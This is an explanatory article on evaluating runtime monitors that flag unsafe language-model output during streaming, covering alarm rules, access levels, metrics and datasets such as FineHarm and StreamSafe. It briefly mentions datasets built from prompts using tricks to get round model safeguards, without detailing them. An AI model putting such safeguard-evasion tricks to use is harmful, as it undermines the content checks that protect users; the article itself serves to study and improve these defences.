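# Benchmarking runtime detection of unsafe output from large language models

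## What a runtime safety monitor does and what it can see

A runtime safety monitor is a program that scores a large language model's output as the model generates it and can raise an alarm before the output is complete. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals fail often enough that many companies add a separate check on the output. In *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) named this task "online safety analysis", where "online" means during generation, and built the first public benchmark for it.

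Papers define "unsafe" differently. Xie and colleagues include false statements, toxic language and bias. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) even counts a wrong answer to a mathematics problem as unsafe. Most recent work on monitors uses the word more narrowly, for text that breaks a written content policy on subjects such as weapons, malware or self-harm. In this narrower sense, the label applies to the response, not the request. For example, a request for arson techniques is harmful, but *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) points out that an answer is safe if it refuses or explains how investigators study fires.

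### Text that arrives one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software around it selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For a response of tokens w₁ to w_T, the probability of the whole is the product of the single steps:

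p(w₁, …, w_T | prompt) = ∏ p(w_t | prompt, w₁, …, w_{t−1})

No generation step depends on a later one, so the text so far, called the prefix, is fixed after each step. A second program can score the prefix while the model computes the next token.

Whether the user sees the prefix is a separate choice. OpenAI describes both options in *Streaming responses*, a guide for developers who use its models through an API (the interface by which one program sends requests to another). By default, OpenAI's servers generate the entire output before sending it. With streaming on, they send it in small chunks as the model generates it. The guide warns that streaming makes moderation harder because partial text may be more difficult to evaluate. If a developer requests moderation scores with a response, the scores arrive only after the full output.

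### Signal, alarm rule and action

A monitor has two parts, a signal and an alarm rule. The signal is a number computed from the prefix, such as a classifier's probability that the text so far is unsafe. The alarm rule turns the sequence of these numbers into a decision whether to flag the text. The surrounding system then takes the next action.

Suppose a stage manager asks an assistant how to close up the theatre, and the model writes, "Kill the lights, then lock the stage door." Lenin and colleagues list "kill the lights" among the innocent phrases that set off safety classifiers. With invented numbers, the monitor's signal might be 0.55 after "Kill", 0.74 after "Kill the", 0.09 after "Kill the lights", and below 0.05 for the rest of the response. If the alarm rule flags the first prefix that scores 0.7 or more, it raises a false alarm at the second word. With a threshold of 0.9, it raises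 no alarm.

The effect of the false alarm depends on the action the system takes. If it stops the response, the stage manager sees only "Kill the" and a notice. If it holds the text back for a further check, the next word shows that the text is harmless, and the stage manager notices a short pause at most. If it escalates the case, a stronger classifier or a human reviewer looks at it.

The alarm comes at the first token t for which s_t ≥ λ, where s_t is the danger score after token t and λ is the threshold. (Schirmer and colleagues score safety instead of danger, so their alarm comes when the score falls below λ.) This rule flags a response exactly when its highest score reaches the threshold, so one high score is enough even if all the others are low.

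Companies already use several of these actions. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers that run on streamed output can end a response midway. The customer's program then receives a stop reason of "refusal" and can send the request to another Anthropic model. Amazon Web Services' *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which the filter buffers and scans chunks of text before the user gets them, which adds some delay. Lenin and colleagues leave the choice of action to whoever deploys their monitor. They also mention replacing the rest of the response with safe text, or letting the response finish and sending it for review.

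### When to check

In post-hoc detection, the older approach, a classifier judges the response once it is complete. Mainstream open guard models (language models that classify text as safe or unsafe) still work this way, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of such models. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) explain the problem with this approach. If the service shows the text as it is generated, the user has read any harmful part before the verdict arrives, and if it withholds the text until the check is done, every user waits. Streaming detection is meant to avoid both problems by judging successive prefixes of the response during generation.

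One simple way to monitor a response as it is generated is to run a post-hoc classifier repeatedly on the growing text. Li and colleagues argue that this wastes computation, because the classifier has to process the same opening words at each step. They also argue that it tends to stop harmful output late, because the classifier was trained only on complete responses and so works best when most of the response is already there.

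*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors by when they run. For a response of T tokens, a token-level monitor runs at steps 1, 2, …, T, a sentence-level monitor runs at the end of each sentence, and a response-level monitor runs once, at step T. The timing matters in the theatre example, where a check at the full stop would have covered a complete and plainly innocent instruction, and the 0.74 after "Kill the" would not have occurred.

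More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check on a safe response had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, then 500 checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 39% of safe responses. In practice, neighbouring prefixes get similar scores, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of checks.

If the monitor waits for the end of a sentence before checking it, a whole harmful sentence may reach the user first. Yu and colleagues address this with a buffer that hides each new sentence while the monitor checks it and the model writes the next one. The display runs about one sentence behind the model, and the user should notice a delay only at the start, provided the monitor keeps pace. Yu and colleagues are arguing for their own sentence-level product, however, and token-level checking can be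 made less erratic. For instance, requiring two high scores in a row before raising an alarm filters out some of the spikes.

### What the monitor can see

Monitors also differ in how much of the model they have access to. Xie and colleagues sort them into three kinds.

- **Black-box** monitors have the text only: the prompt and the response so far.
- **Grey-box** monitors also have the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens, which show for instance where it was unsure how to go on.
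- **White-box** monitors have the model's internals as well, above all its activations, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to the next token. A small classifier that reads them is called a probe.

The terms describe access to the monitored model, not to the monitor. A guard model with public weights is still a black-box monitor if it receives only another model's text.

A customer who reaches a model through an API always has black-box access to it. OpenAI's *Streaming events* also documents a field for log probabilities in streamed chunks, so a customer can build a grey-box monitor wherever the service fills in that field. The company that runs the model has white-box access, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) on their own machines. The developer can use all three kinds of access and choose between them based on accuracy and cost.

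The same divide limits outsiders who want to evaluate a company's monitor. When Anthropic stops a response, the documented reply contains a policy category and a short explanation, but no score or threshold. A researcher can count these stops but cannot work out from them how the monitor would have performed with a different alarm rule.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Tests of monitors are easy to confuse with tests of models because both use harmful prompts and report percentages. *Guardians and Offenders*, a survey by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), sorts 372 studies partly by whether the language model is the source of harm or the means of catching it. To test a model, researchers send it prompts and count how many of its responses are unsafe. To test a monitor, they give it responses that are already labeled and count the alarms. If they test the two together, they can't tell how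 much of the result is due to the model and how much to the monitor. For example, if a model gives 10 unsafe responses per thousand and its monitor catches 8 of them, 2 get through. The same number get through if a safer model gives 2 per thousand and its monitor never fires.

For the monitor alone, everything starts from a count. Suppose a benchmark holds 1,000 complete responses, 100 unsafe and 900 safe, and a monitor runs over all of them at two thresholds. (The figures are again invented.)

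| Threshold | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 10 | 180 | 720 |

The *detection rate*, also called recall, power or true positive rate, is the share of unsafe responses that the monitor flags. At the higher threshold, it is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of safe responses that the monitor flags at any point, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 out of 125, or 64%.

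*F1* combines precision and detection rate into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

F1 is 0.71 at the higher threshold. At the lower threshold, the monitor catches ten more unsafe responses, but its precision drops to 33% and its F1 to 0.49.

*AUC*, the area under the curve, measures a monitor's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. The table gives two points on this curve, and the area under straight lines through them is about 0.91. AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half, so a monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

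Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common unsafe responses are. In this benchmark, a tenth of the responses are unsafe. If the same monitor, at the same higher threshold, checked 100,000 responses of which only 100 were unsafe, it would still catch 80 but would also flag 4,995 safe ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct, and its F1 would be 0.03, although its detection rate, false alarm rate and AUC would be unchanged. F1 on a test set with a high share of unsafe responses is therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in ordinary traffic.

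### One label, many moments

So far each response has counted once, as flagged or not flagged. But a streaming monitor produces a score at every check, so the evaluator has to choose which one to use. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports two versions of F1. Response-level F1 uses only the score at the last token, as a post-hoc judge would. Streaming F1 counts a response as flagged if any token triggers an alarm, which is closer to real use, where one alarm ends the response. AUC also needs one score per response, which should be the highest if the monitor stops the response the first time a score crosses the threshold.

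Streaming F1 does not measure whether the monitor fired at the right moment. Most test sets have one label per response, and the usual scoring method counts a response as flagged if the monitor fires at any point. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on a monitor that needs no token-level labels, scores this way. Suppose an unsafe response of 200 tokens opens with a caveat and harmless background, then reaches a dangerous procedure at token 120. Monitors that fire at tokens 5, 121 and 195 all get the same credit, though the first fired before anything unsafe appeared and the last let through about 75 tokens of the procedure.

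That earliest alarm is hard to score because the text so far may not show whether the response will be unsafe. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which may continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed recipe. An alarm at this point counts as a false alarm if the response turns out to be safe, but if it turns out to be unsafe, the same alarm counts as a success and scores very well on any measure of speed.

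A guard they trained on ordinary data reached an average F1 of 72.8 out of 100 on six benchmarks, even though it was mostly judging the prompt rather than the response. When they gave it pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, it judged only 13.9% of the pairs correctly.

One can't tell from a response's overall label when a monitor should flag it. Li and colleagues had a language model label every sentence in nearly 13,000 harmful responses. In the responses that answered harmful prompts, it marked only 46% of the sentences as harmful. The harmful words were spread fairly evenly from beginning to end.

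The alarm at token 5 may have done no damage, since the response did become unsafe, but whether it was a good alarm depends on how often that opening leads to harmless text. A single recorded response can't show this because it contains only one continuation. Live use shows even less, because a monitor that stops a response prevents anyone from seeing what would have come next. Benchmarks partly solve this problem by replaying complete responses prefix by prefix. To distinguish a timely alarm from a lucky or late one, they also need the onset, the first point at which the content is unsafe under the labelling policy. In the 200-token example, the onset is token 120, which a label for the whole response does not record.

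## The first benchmark and how to read its scores

In April 2024, most research on catching bad output from language models dealt with finished responses. Xie and colleagues released a benchmark as a preprint that month to test whether existing detection methods would also work while a model was still writing. It covers eight language models, eight methods, seven datasets and five metrics, on tasks that include answering questions, continuing a text, translating and programming. The models are long out of date, but the way the benchmark labels and scores responses is still worth understanding because a high score can mean much less than it seems to.

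### What people can tell from a quarter of a response

Online detection only makes sense if the beginning of a response gives some sign of how it will turn out. To check this, Xie and colleagues ran a pilot study in which people judged 50 unsafe outputs cut off at 25, 50 and 75% of their length. At 25%, people recognised 88% of the untruthful answers and about 71% of the toxic continuations, but only 8% of the programs that would fail their tests.

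The gap between answers and programs arises because an untruthful answer often makes its false claim in the first few words and then elaborates, whereas a program can go wrong in its last line. For example, a function that should return the second-highest number in a list might sort the list and pick the second from the top, or it might remove duplicates first. For the list 4, 9, 9, the first version returns 9 and the second returns 4. If a test expects 4, the first version fails, yet both may open with the same function name, comment and check for an empty list. That opening contains no error to find. A monitor could still guess that the model tends to fail on problems of this kind, but that would be a forecast based on the prompt.

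Every output in the pilot was unsafe, which is a serious gap. Without safe outputs for comparison, the pilot gives no false alarm rate, and a reader who called every fragment unsafe would have scored 100%. The false alarm rate greatly affects how many of a reader's objections are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are untruthful and a reader catches 88% of them, or 44. If the reader also objects to 1% of the truthful answers, about four in five objections are correct. If the reader objects to 30% of the truthful answers, only about one in eight is correct.

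The result for programs suggests that people weren't simply calling everything unsafe when they read code. It gives little evidence of how they would have treated a harmless story that opens with an insult. So the pilot supports only the claim that some unsafe outputs look unsafe early on, and that how many do depends heavily on the task.

### How the methods compute a signal

The benchmark includes methods for all three kinds of access. Those described here check for unfamiliar activations, uncertainty, or inconsistency between several answers, and none was designed to recognise dangerous content itself.

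*Box abstraction* is a white-box method. The evaluator runs the model on reference examples, records the activations in one layer, and groups similar ones into clusters. The lowest and highest values of each neuron in a cluster define a box. If the activations for a new prefix fall outside every box, the monitor raises an alarm. With only two neurons, a box might run from 0.2 to 0.6 on the first and from 1.0 to 1.5 on the second. Activations of 0.4 and 2.1 would fall outside this box because 2.1 is above the second neuron's range.

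A *quantitative* version measures the distance to the cluster centres instead. In the example, the centre of the box is at (0.4, 1.25), so the second prefix is 0.85 away from it. This distance is a graded signal, so an evaluator can make the monitor stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold.

Researchers first developed both ideas mainly for image classifiers. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates two aims that this older literature often mixes up. A monitor may try to flag data unlike the training data, or data on which the model will fail. The two overlap only partly, because a model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and fail on a familiar one. The same problem arises with text, where a harmless experimental poem may produce unusual activations and a routine insult may produce ordinary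 ones.

*Entropy* and *likelihood* are grey-box signals. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H_t = −∑ p_t(v) log p_t(v)

where p_t(v) is the probability of token v at step t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. A likelihood signal ignores the alternatives and uses only the probability of the token that the model actually wrote, usually as −log p. A token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and a token with a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6.

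These formulas give one number per token, so the monitor has to combine them into a signal for the prefix, which it can do by taking the average or the maximum. With an average, a long run of confident tokens can dilute one uncertain token. The maximum can never fall as the response grows, so one very uncertain token near the beginning keeps the signal high for the rest of the response.

*SelfCheckGPT* is a black-box method that compares several of the model's answers to the same question. If the model has learned a fact, most of the answers should include it, whereas invented details tend to vary. The extra answers take time and computation, which is a bigger drawback when checking during generation than afterwards.

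Uncertainty and inconsistency are plausible signs of a mistake, but much less clearly signs of harm. A model can assign high probability to every word in a threat and write much the same threat five times in a row. Later studies have tested token probabilities on harmful text more directly.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Besides AUC, Xie and colleagues report three metrics from research on robots and vehicles. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues proposed them in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) for systems that rely on machine learning to see, such as a car that has to detect pedestrians. They wanted to know how much safer a monitor makes the whole system and how much it interferes with the system's job.

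They therefore give each outcome two values. The *safety return* is high if nothing dangerous happens, and the *mission return* is high if the system gets its job done. The three metrics are differences between average returns:

- **Safety Gain** is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it.
- **Residual Hazard** is the safety return of a perfect model minus the safety return of the real model with its monitor.
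- **Availability Cost** is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

Everything depends on how the evaluator sets the returns. In the simplest scheme that Guerin and colleagues describe, each return is either 0 or 1. Applied to a language model, it looks like this:

| Response | Alarm | Safety return | Mission return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Yes | 1 | 0 |
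| Unsafe | No | 0 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Only a missed unsafe response lowers the safety return, and only a false alarm lowers the mission return.

In the invented benchmark of 1,000 responses from the previous section, the monitor with a threshold of 0.9 caught 80 of the 100 unsafe responses and flagged 45 safe ones. Its Safety Gain is 80 out of 1,000, or 0.08. Its Residual Hazard is 0.02 and its Availability Cost is 0.045. At a threshold of 0.7, the three figures are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.18.

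With these returns, the metrics are familiar rates multiplied by the share of safe or unsafe responses. If u is the share of unsafe responses, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then:

Safety Gain = u × D

Residual Hazard = u × (1 − D)

Availability Cost = (1 − u) × F

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard always add up to u, which is 0.10 at both thresholds in the example. Guerin and colleagues prove a general version that holds for any choice of returns. Adding the two definitions cancels the monitored system's safety return and leaves the difference in safety return between a perfect model and the unmonitored one, which no monitor can change.

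In Xie and colleagues' tables, Safety Gain and Residual Hazard also add up to the same total for a given model and dataset, whichever method produced them. A method that does better on one must do better on the other, so counting them as two separate wins counts the same result twice.

The sum of Safety Gain and Residual Hazard also lets a reader calculate the ordinary detection and false alarm rates. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors for an image classifier on photographs with altered lighting, and scored them on catching the classifier's errors. The monitor that used the classifier's own features had a Safety Gain of 0.074, a Residual Hazard of 0.251 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. The first two add up to 0.325, so the classifier was wrong on 32.5% of the images and right on 67.5%. Dividing the Safety Gain by 0.325 gives a detection rate of 22.8%, and dividing the Availability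 Cost by 0.675 gives a false alarm rate of 22.8%. The monitor was no better than flagging images at random, which is hard to see from the three published numbers. The other monitor, which used features from a separate network, had a detection rate of 57% and a false alarm rate of 45%.

In the language model benchmark, dividing Availability Cost by the share of safe responses does not give the false alarm rate, because the cost also depends partly on how many unsafe responses a monitor catches. The appendix to Xie and colleagues' paper includes a value of +0.2, absent from the simple 0-or-1 scheme, that according to the text applies only to correct alarms. The formula printed in the appendix doesn't match that description, but the published costs do.

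### A high gain from a weak detector

Safety Gain can be misleading on its own. On MBPP, a set of basic Python programming problems, the maximum-entropy method had a Safety Gain of 0.64, but its AUC was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The two numbers are compatible because so many of the programs failed. With the returns in the table above, a Safety Gain of 0.64 means that 64% of all the programs were both faulty and flagged. If 70% were faulty (an invented figure), the monitor caught about 91% of the faulty ones. But an AUC of 0.53 allows only a small gap between the detection rate (D) and the false alarm rate (F). If the curve consists of two straight lines through the chosen threshold, its area is (1 + D − F) ÷ 2, so the gap is about 6 percentage points. The monitor would therefore also have flagged about 85% of the programs that worked.

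A monitor that flags every program does even better on this dataset, with the best possible Safety Gain (0.70) and Residual Hazard (zero). A monitor that catches 60% of the faulty programs and flags only 5% of the working ones has a Safety Gain of 0.42. It would rank clearly lower on that metric, although it is the only one of the three that distinguishes faulty programs from working ones with any success.

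Availability Cost is meant to expose monitors that flag too much, but it understates the problem when most responses are unsafe, because there are few safe ones to lose. A monitor that flags everything has an Availability Cost of 0.30 on this dataset, but would score 0.90 on one where a tenth of the responses are unsafe, making it unusable for an operator whose model rarely produces unsafe output.

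Comparing Safety Gain across datasets is also a mistake. On a dataset where 10% of responses are unsafe, a perfect monitor has a Safety Gain of 0.10, while a nearly random monitor has 0.64 on MBPP. Guerin and colleagues warn that their metrics are valid only for a particular model in a particular setting.

### What one alarm does to the whole system

Much of Guerin and colleagues' paper shows what goes wrong when evaluators use returns of 0 and 1 without considering the system around the monitor. They did not intend everyone to use those values.

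One experiment simulated a car that brakes when a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles. It ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare, and scored the same monitor in two ways. The first evaluation measured how well the monitor caught the pedestrian detector's errors in individual images. The monitor did well, with a Safety Gain of 0.187, a Residual Hazard of 0.060 and an Availability Cost of only 0.065. The second evaluation measured what happened to the car. Without the monitor, the car had an accident in 15% of the simulations. The monitor prevented half of these accidents, but the car lost 80% of its driving time.

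The cost rose from 0.065 to 0.80 because an alarm stopped the car for good, so a false alarm early in a run meant losing every later frame. A monitor that ends a harmless response likewise loses the rest of it, even if it would have scored every later token correctly. An evaluation that counts each token separately would miss most of this loss.

A third experiment involved a drone that has to make an emergency landing. The monitor rejects landing sites that look dangerous. It had a Safety Gain of 0.805 when scored on its ability to reject bad sites, but 0.108 when Guerin and colleagues compared the sites where the drone would actually have landed. The second score was lower because a false alarm can itself be dangerous. If the monitor rejects a good site and there is no other, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is.

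The 0-or-1 scheme treats every alarm as harmless to safety, and for a language model this is sometimes wrong too. A monitor that cuts off instructions for stopping heavy bleeding because they mention blood and wounds may leave someone worse off than having no monitor. An evaluator could assign such cases a lower safety return, but would then have to judge each type of response, which is harder than marking responses safe or unsafe.

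### Closed models and hybrid methods

Xie and colleagues also tested closed models, but could not use white-box methods on them because the models' parameters are not public. The tests used only 100 instances per dataset.

One hundred responses is a small sample for comparing monitors. A detection rate depends only on the unsafe responses, so if 20 of the 100 are unsafe, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. AUC is almost as imprecise. With 20 unsafe and 80 safe responses, random guessing will often produce an AUC anywhere between about 0.36 and 0.64. The closed-model results can therefore reveal a very good or very bad method, but small differences in rank mean little.

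The final experiments combine several methods into one verdict. This is reasonable because activations, token probabilities and repeated answers may help detect different kinds of failure. Xie and colleagues call the results promising and suggest such combinations for future work. Their individual methods had different strengths, and they recommend choosing among them based on the task and application.

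The figures for the hybrids need some caution, however. One hybrid picks among its component methods at random and has a Safety Gain of 0.26, nearly double its components' average of 0.14. If it picks one method for each response and follows that method's verdict, its expected Safety Gain equals that average, because each method decides an equal share of the cases, so random choice alone should not produce the higher score.

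The gap may arise because the hybrid picks a new method at every check during a response, which would give it many chances to pick one that raises an alarm. This would increase both its Safety Gain and its false alarms. Chance variation or a wrong entry among the components could also explain the gap.

At least one entry looks wrong. The comparison of hybrids gives the quantitative method the same figures on MBPP that another table gives it on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. Someone probably copied the wrong row. A row called "Random" is also puzzling, because its AUC is 0.72 in the comparison of hybrids and 0.52 in the main results, while a monitor that guesses should stay close to 0.5. Both numbers may be correct if "Random" means a pure guess in one place and a random choice among working methods in the other.

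The comparison also leaves out the methods that use maximum entropy and maximum likelihood, so it doesn't show how the hybrids perform against the method that scored 0.64 on MBPP. Combining methods may still be a good idea, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Whether a wrong answer is an unsafe one

The programs in these experiments count as unsafe because they fail unit tests, which are short automatic checks that a function returns the right result. Similarly, the benchmark counts a translation as unsafe if its BLEU score is low. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation written in advance.

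This meaning of "unsafe" is much broader than most people would expect. Xie and colleagues justify it by arguing that people understand so little about how language models work that there are doubts about the models' safety in several respects, including truthfulness, robustness and fairness. On this view, a model is safe to use only if people can rely on its output.

The argument has some merit, because a wrong dose in a translated prescription or a bug in a medical device's software can kill someone. The broad usage was also still current in 2026, when Schirmer and colleagues counted wrong mathematical answers as unsafe.

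It also fits the field that the metrics come from. Dario and colleagues study a system that finds the runway in images taken as an aircraft lands. An error in that system's output is almost by definition a hazard, because the aircraft may act on it within seconds. A Python function that fails its unit test is less of a hazard, because the test that makes it "unsafe" would normally stop anyone from using it.

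Guerin and colleagues object to treating all errors alike, even for perception systems, because mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30 is worse than mistaking a limit of 30 for one of 20. Their metrics can account for this, since an evaluator can give the worse error a lower safety return. With returns of only 0 and 1, however, a clumsy translation counts the same as a violent threat.

The labels also have problems. If the reference translation is "They cancelled the show this evening" and the model writes "Tonight's performance was called off", the translation is correct but its BLEU score is zero because the two sentences share no words. Unit tests measure correctness more reliably, but correct code can be harmful. Malware that works as requested would pass its tests and count as safe, while malware with a bug that kept it from doing anything would count as unsafe.

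For this reason, a method's results on programs or translations are no evidence that it can detect harmful content, and an average over all seven datasets is weak evidence. Signals based on uncertainty might score well on that average because they detect mistakes, yet miss harmful text that the model generates with confidence. The toxicity results, read separately, are more informative, but they cover offensive language, which a reader can often spot in a few words, and not calmly written instructions for making a weapon.

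## Collecting test responses and marking where harm begins

Since 2025, researchers have built datasets that label harmful content directly instead of inferring it from a failed program or a poor translation. They still have to choose the prompts, the models that answer them and who labels the answers. These choices can change a score more than switching to another monitor. For example, one guard model has an F1 of 93.2 out of 100 on "Safe-RLHF" in one paper and 63.2 on "SafeRLHF" in another.

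Three datasets made for streaming detection differ on nearly all these choices. Li and colleagues built FineHarm to train a monitor that judges each token. Another team, Li and colleagues at Alibaba, built StreamGuardBench to test a probe called Kelp. Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe for SentGuard, their sentence-level monitor.

| | FineHarm | StreamGuardBench | StreamSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 29,082 responses | 268,000 prompt-response pairs | 8,900 full and 52,600 partial conversations |
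| Source of responses | An older dataset and an uncensored model | The ten models that the monitors are meant to protect | Several language models and a public dataset, Aegis 2.0 |
| Finest label | Token | Whole response | Sentence |

The dataset sizes are not directly comparable. Most items in StreamSafe are openings of conversations that the dataset also includes in full, and its test set has only 1,200 conversations. FineHarm's test set has about 2,900 responses, a tenth of its total. StreamGuardBench has about 27,000 pairs per model on average, although its list of ten models includes Qwen2.5-Omni-7B twice, once for text and once for images.

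Yu and colleagues split their conversations into training and test sets before cutting them into prefixes. Otherwise, the first half of a response could have ended up in SentGuard's training set and the whole response in its test set.

### What a monitor can guess from the prompt

In FineHarm, the prompt alone is a good predictor of the response's label. Of the 18,768 responses to harmful prompts, 12,677 are harmful, compared with only 160 of the 10,314 responses to harmless prompts. A program that flagged every response to a harmful prompt, without reading any of the responses, would therefore have a detection rate of 99%, an F1 of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 37%.

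Length is another clue, because the harmful responses average 416 words and the benign ones 216. A monitor that checks every word therefore has more chances to fire on a harmful response. If every response had the average length for its label, an alarm that went off at random, with a 0.3% chance at each word, would flag 71% of the harmful responses and 48% of the benign ones.

Dataset builders can weaken the first clue by pairing safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, as Yu and colleagues did for part of StreamSafe. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built a larger collection in a similar way for *WildGuard*. They sent each prompt to several language models with an added sentence telling the model either to comply or to refuse, which gave them both compliant answers and refusals for the same prompt.

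Rao and colleagues also varied the prompts. Some were direct requests, and others combined a request with two to seven tricks taken from real conversations in which users tried to get around a model's safeguards. They added harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. Without these, a test can't show whether a monitor responds to the meaning of a response or only to dangerous words in it.

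### Responses from the protected model

Models trained to be safe rarely write unsafe responses, so dataset builders often get them elsewhere. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* says the Qwen team used base models, which have not yet had that training. Li and colleagues used an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 to generate some of FineHarm's harmful responses and took the rest from the WildGuard collection, whose responses came from models such as GPT-3.5, Vicuna and Mistral 7B.

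The result is a static dataset, which stays the same whichever model the monitor is meant to protect. The Alibaba team objects that the protected model never generates anything in such a test. If the monitor is white-box, the protected model only processes another model's text and supplies activations. The team wanted on-policy responses, meaning ones generated by the protected model, so it gave each of its ten models prompts from four existing safety datasets and labelled the responses.

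For example, suppose a grey-box monitor is applied to a well-trained model that almost always refuses a certain request and gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.001 as the first word. If a static test response begins with "Sure", the likelihood signal jumps to 6.9. The signal jumps because this model would be unlikely to write that text, but the jump could be mistaken for detection of harm. In real use, the model writes every unsafe response itself, usually with words to which it assigns a fairly high probability, so the signal may be much weaker.

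The argument is weaker for black-box monitors because they have no access to the probabilities or activations. But old responses may still differ from current ones in style, length and how harmful content appears.

On-policy testing takes a lot of work because the evaluator has to generate and label a new set of responses for every model, and again after an update that changes how the model writes. A safer model also produces fewer unsafe responses to test with. If only 2% of its responses are unsafe, a set of 1,000 has about 20, too few to measure a detection rate precisely.

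F1 is also hard to compare across protected models because it falls as unsafe responses become rarer, so the same monitor would score lower on a safer model.

The Alibaba team turned off random sampling, so each model gives the same answer whenever someone repeats the test. But many services use random sampling, so their users may receive responses that the benchmark doesn't include. Sampling several responses per prompt would cover more of these responses but multiply the labelling work.

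A static dataset lets researchers compare black-box monitors on the same text and have people label that text carefully. Rao and colleagues had three people judge each of the 1,725 prompt-response pairs in their test set. Labeling StreamGuardBench the same way would take more than 800,000 judgments, and researchers would have to repeat the work for each new model.

### One response with three possible onsets

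Even careful annotators can disagree about where harm begins. Suppose a content policy forbids helping people get into a cinema without paying, and a model writes:

> I'll help you get into the film without paying. Cinemas make most of their money from popcorn. The side door by the car park opens from the inside when a film ends. Wait there until people come out, then walk in past them. Enjoy the film.

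A response-level label marks the whole response "unsafe". At sentence level, an annotator might mark the third and fourth sentences as harmful and the other three as harmless. At token level, the annotator would have to decide which words in those two sentences to mark as harmful, even though words like "door" and "wait" are harmless on their own.

The onset depends on what the policy counts as help. It could be the stated intent in the first sentence, the first usable detail in the third, or the completed instruction in the fourth. Each reading gives different labels to the same prefixes:

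| Prefix ends after | Stated intent | First usable detail | Completed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Sentence 2 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Sentence 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Sentence 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Sentence 5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A monitor that raises its alarm after the second sentence is one sentence late on the first reading of where harm begins, one early on the second and two early on the third, even though the monitor itself hasn't changed.

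Marking harm where the model first says it will help gives the system the best chance to stop the response before it reveals anything. But the model may then only recommend a cheap matinee, which would make the label wrong. Waiting for a complete instruction avoids that mistake, but by then the user knows about the side door and can probably work out the rest. The right choice also depends on the type of harm, since a threat or an insult contains no instruction to wait for and does its damage as soon as someone reads it.

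The last sentence, "Enjoy the film", is harmless on its own, but the response remains unsafe after it. FineHarm labels individual sentences, so a sentence labeled harmless can follow one labeled harmful. StreamSafe labels all the text so far, and Yu and colleagues check that no prefix is labeled safe after an earlier one was labeled unsafe.

### From a sentence label to a token label

For FineHarm, Li and colleagues first tried to find harmful words by comparing the probabilities that an uncensored model and its safety-trained counterpart gave to each token. They also asked a strong language model to pick out the words directly. They inspected the results and found neither method good enough.

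They settled on a simpler rule. A language model labels each sentence harmful or benign, and software then identifies the parts of speech. In a harmful sentence, every noun, verb and adjective is labeled harmful, and every other word is labeled benign. In "Wait there until people come out, then walk in past them", the harmful words would be "wait", "people", "come" and "walk".

Every token gets a label, but the labels don't show where within a sentence the harm begins. If the annotating model marks the sentence about the side door as harmful, "side" gets a harmful label before the response has revealed anything about the door. FineHarm can help evaluators find the first harmful sentence, but a difference of three or four tokens between two monitors means little.

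Li and colleagues kept only responses whose sentence labels matched the overall label. A harmful response had to contain at least one harmful sentence, and a benign response had to contain none. The number of harmful responses fell from 14,064 to 12,837, and the number of benign responses fell from 29,564 to 16,245. If this filter caused the whole drop, the language model labeled at least one sentence harmful in 45% of the responses that already had a benign label.

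Some of those objections may have been correct, so removing the responses gives cleaner labels. But the filter probably also removed many safe responses that contain risky-sounding sentences, such as explanations of how a crime works. These are the most likely to cause false alarms, so a test without them is too easy.

For each unsafe response, StreamSafe starts with a single judgment of which sentence first shows evidence of harm. A program then cuts the response into pieces and labels the prefixes. It cuts at commas as well as full stops, so StreamSafe's "sentences" are often only parts of sentences, averaging about 10 tokens. It also cuts at the points inside decimal numbers and web addresses, so it would split "4.50" in two.

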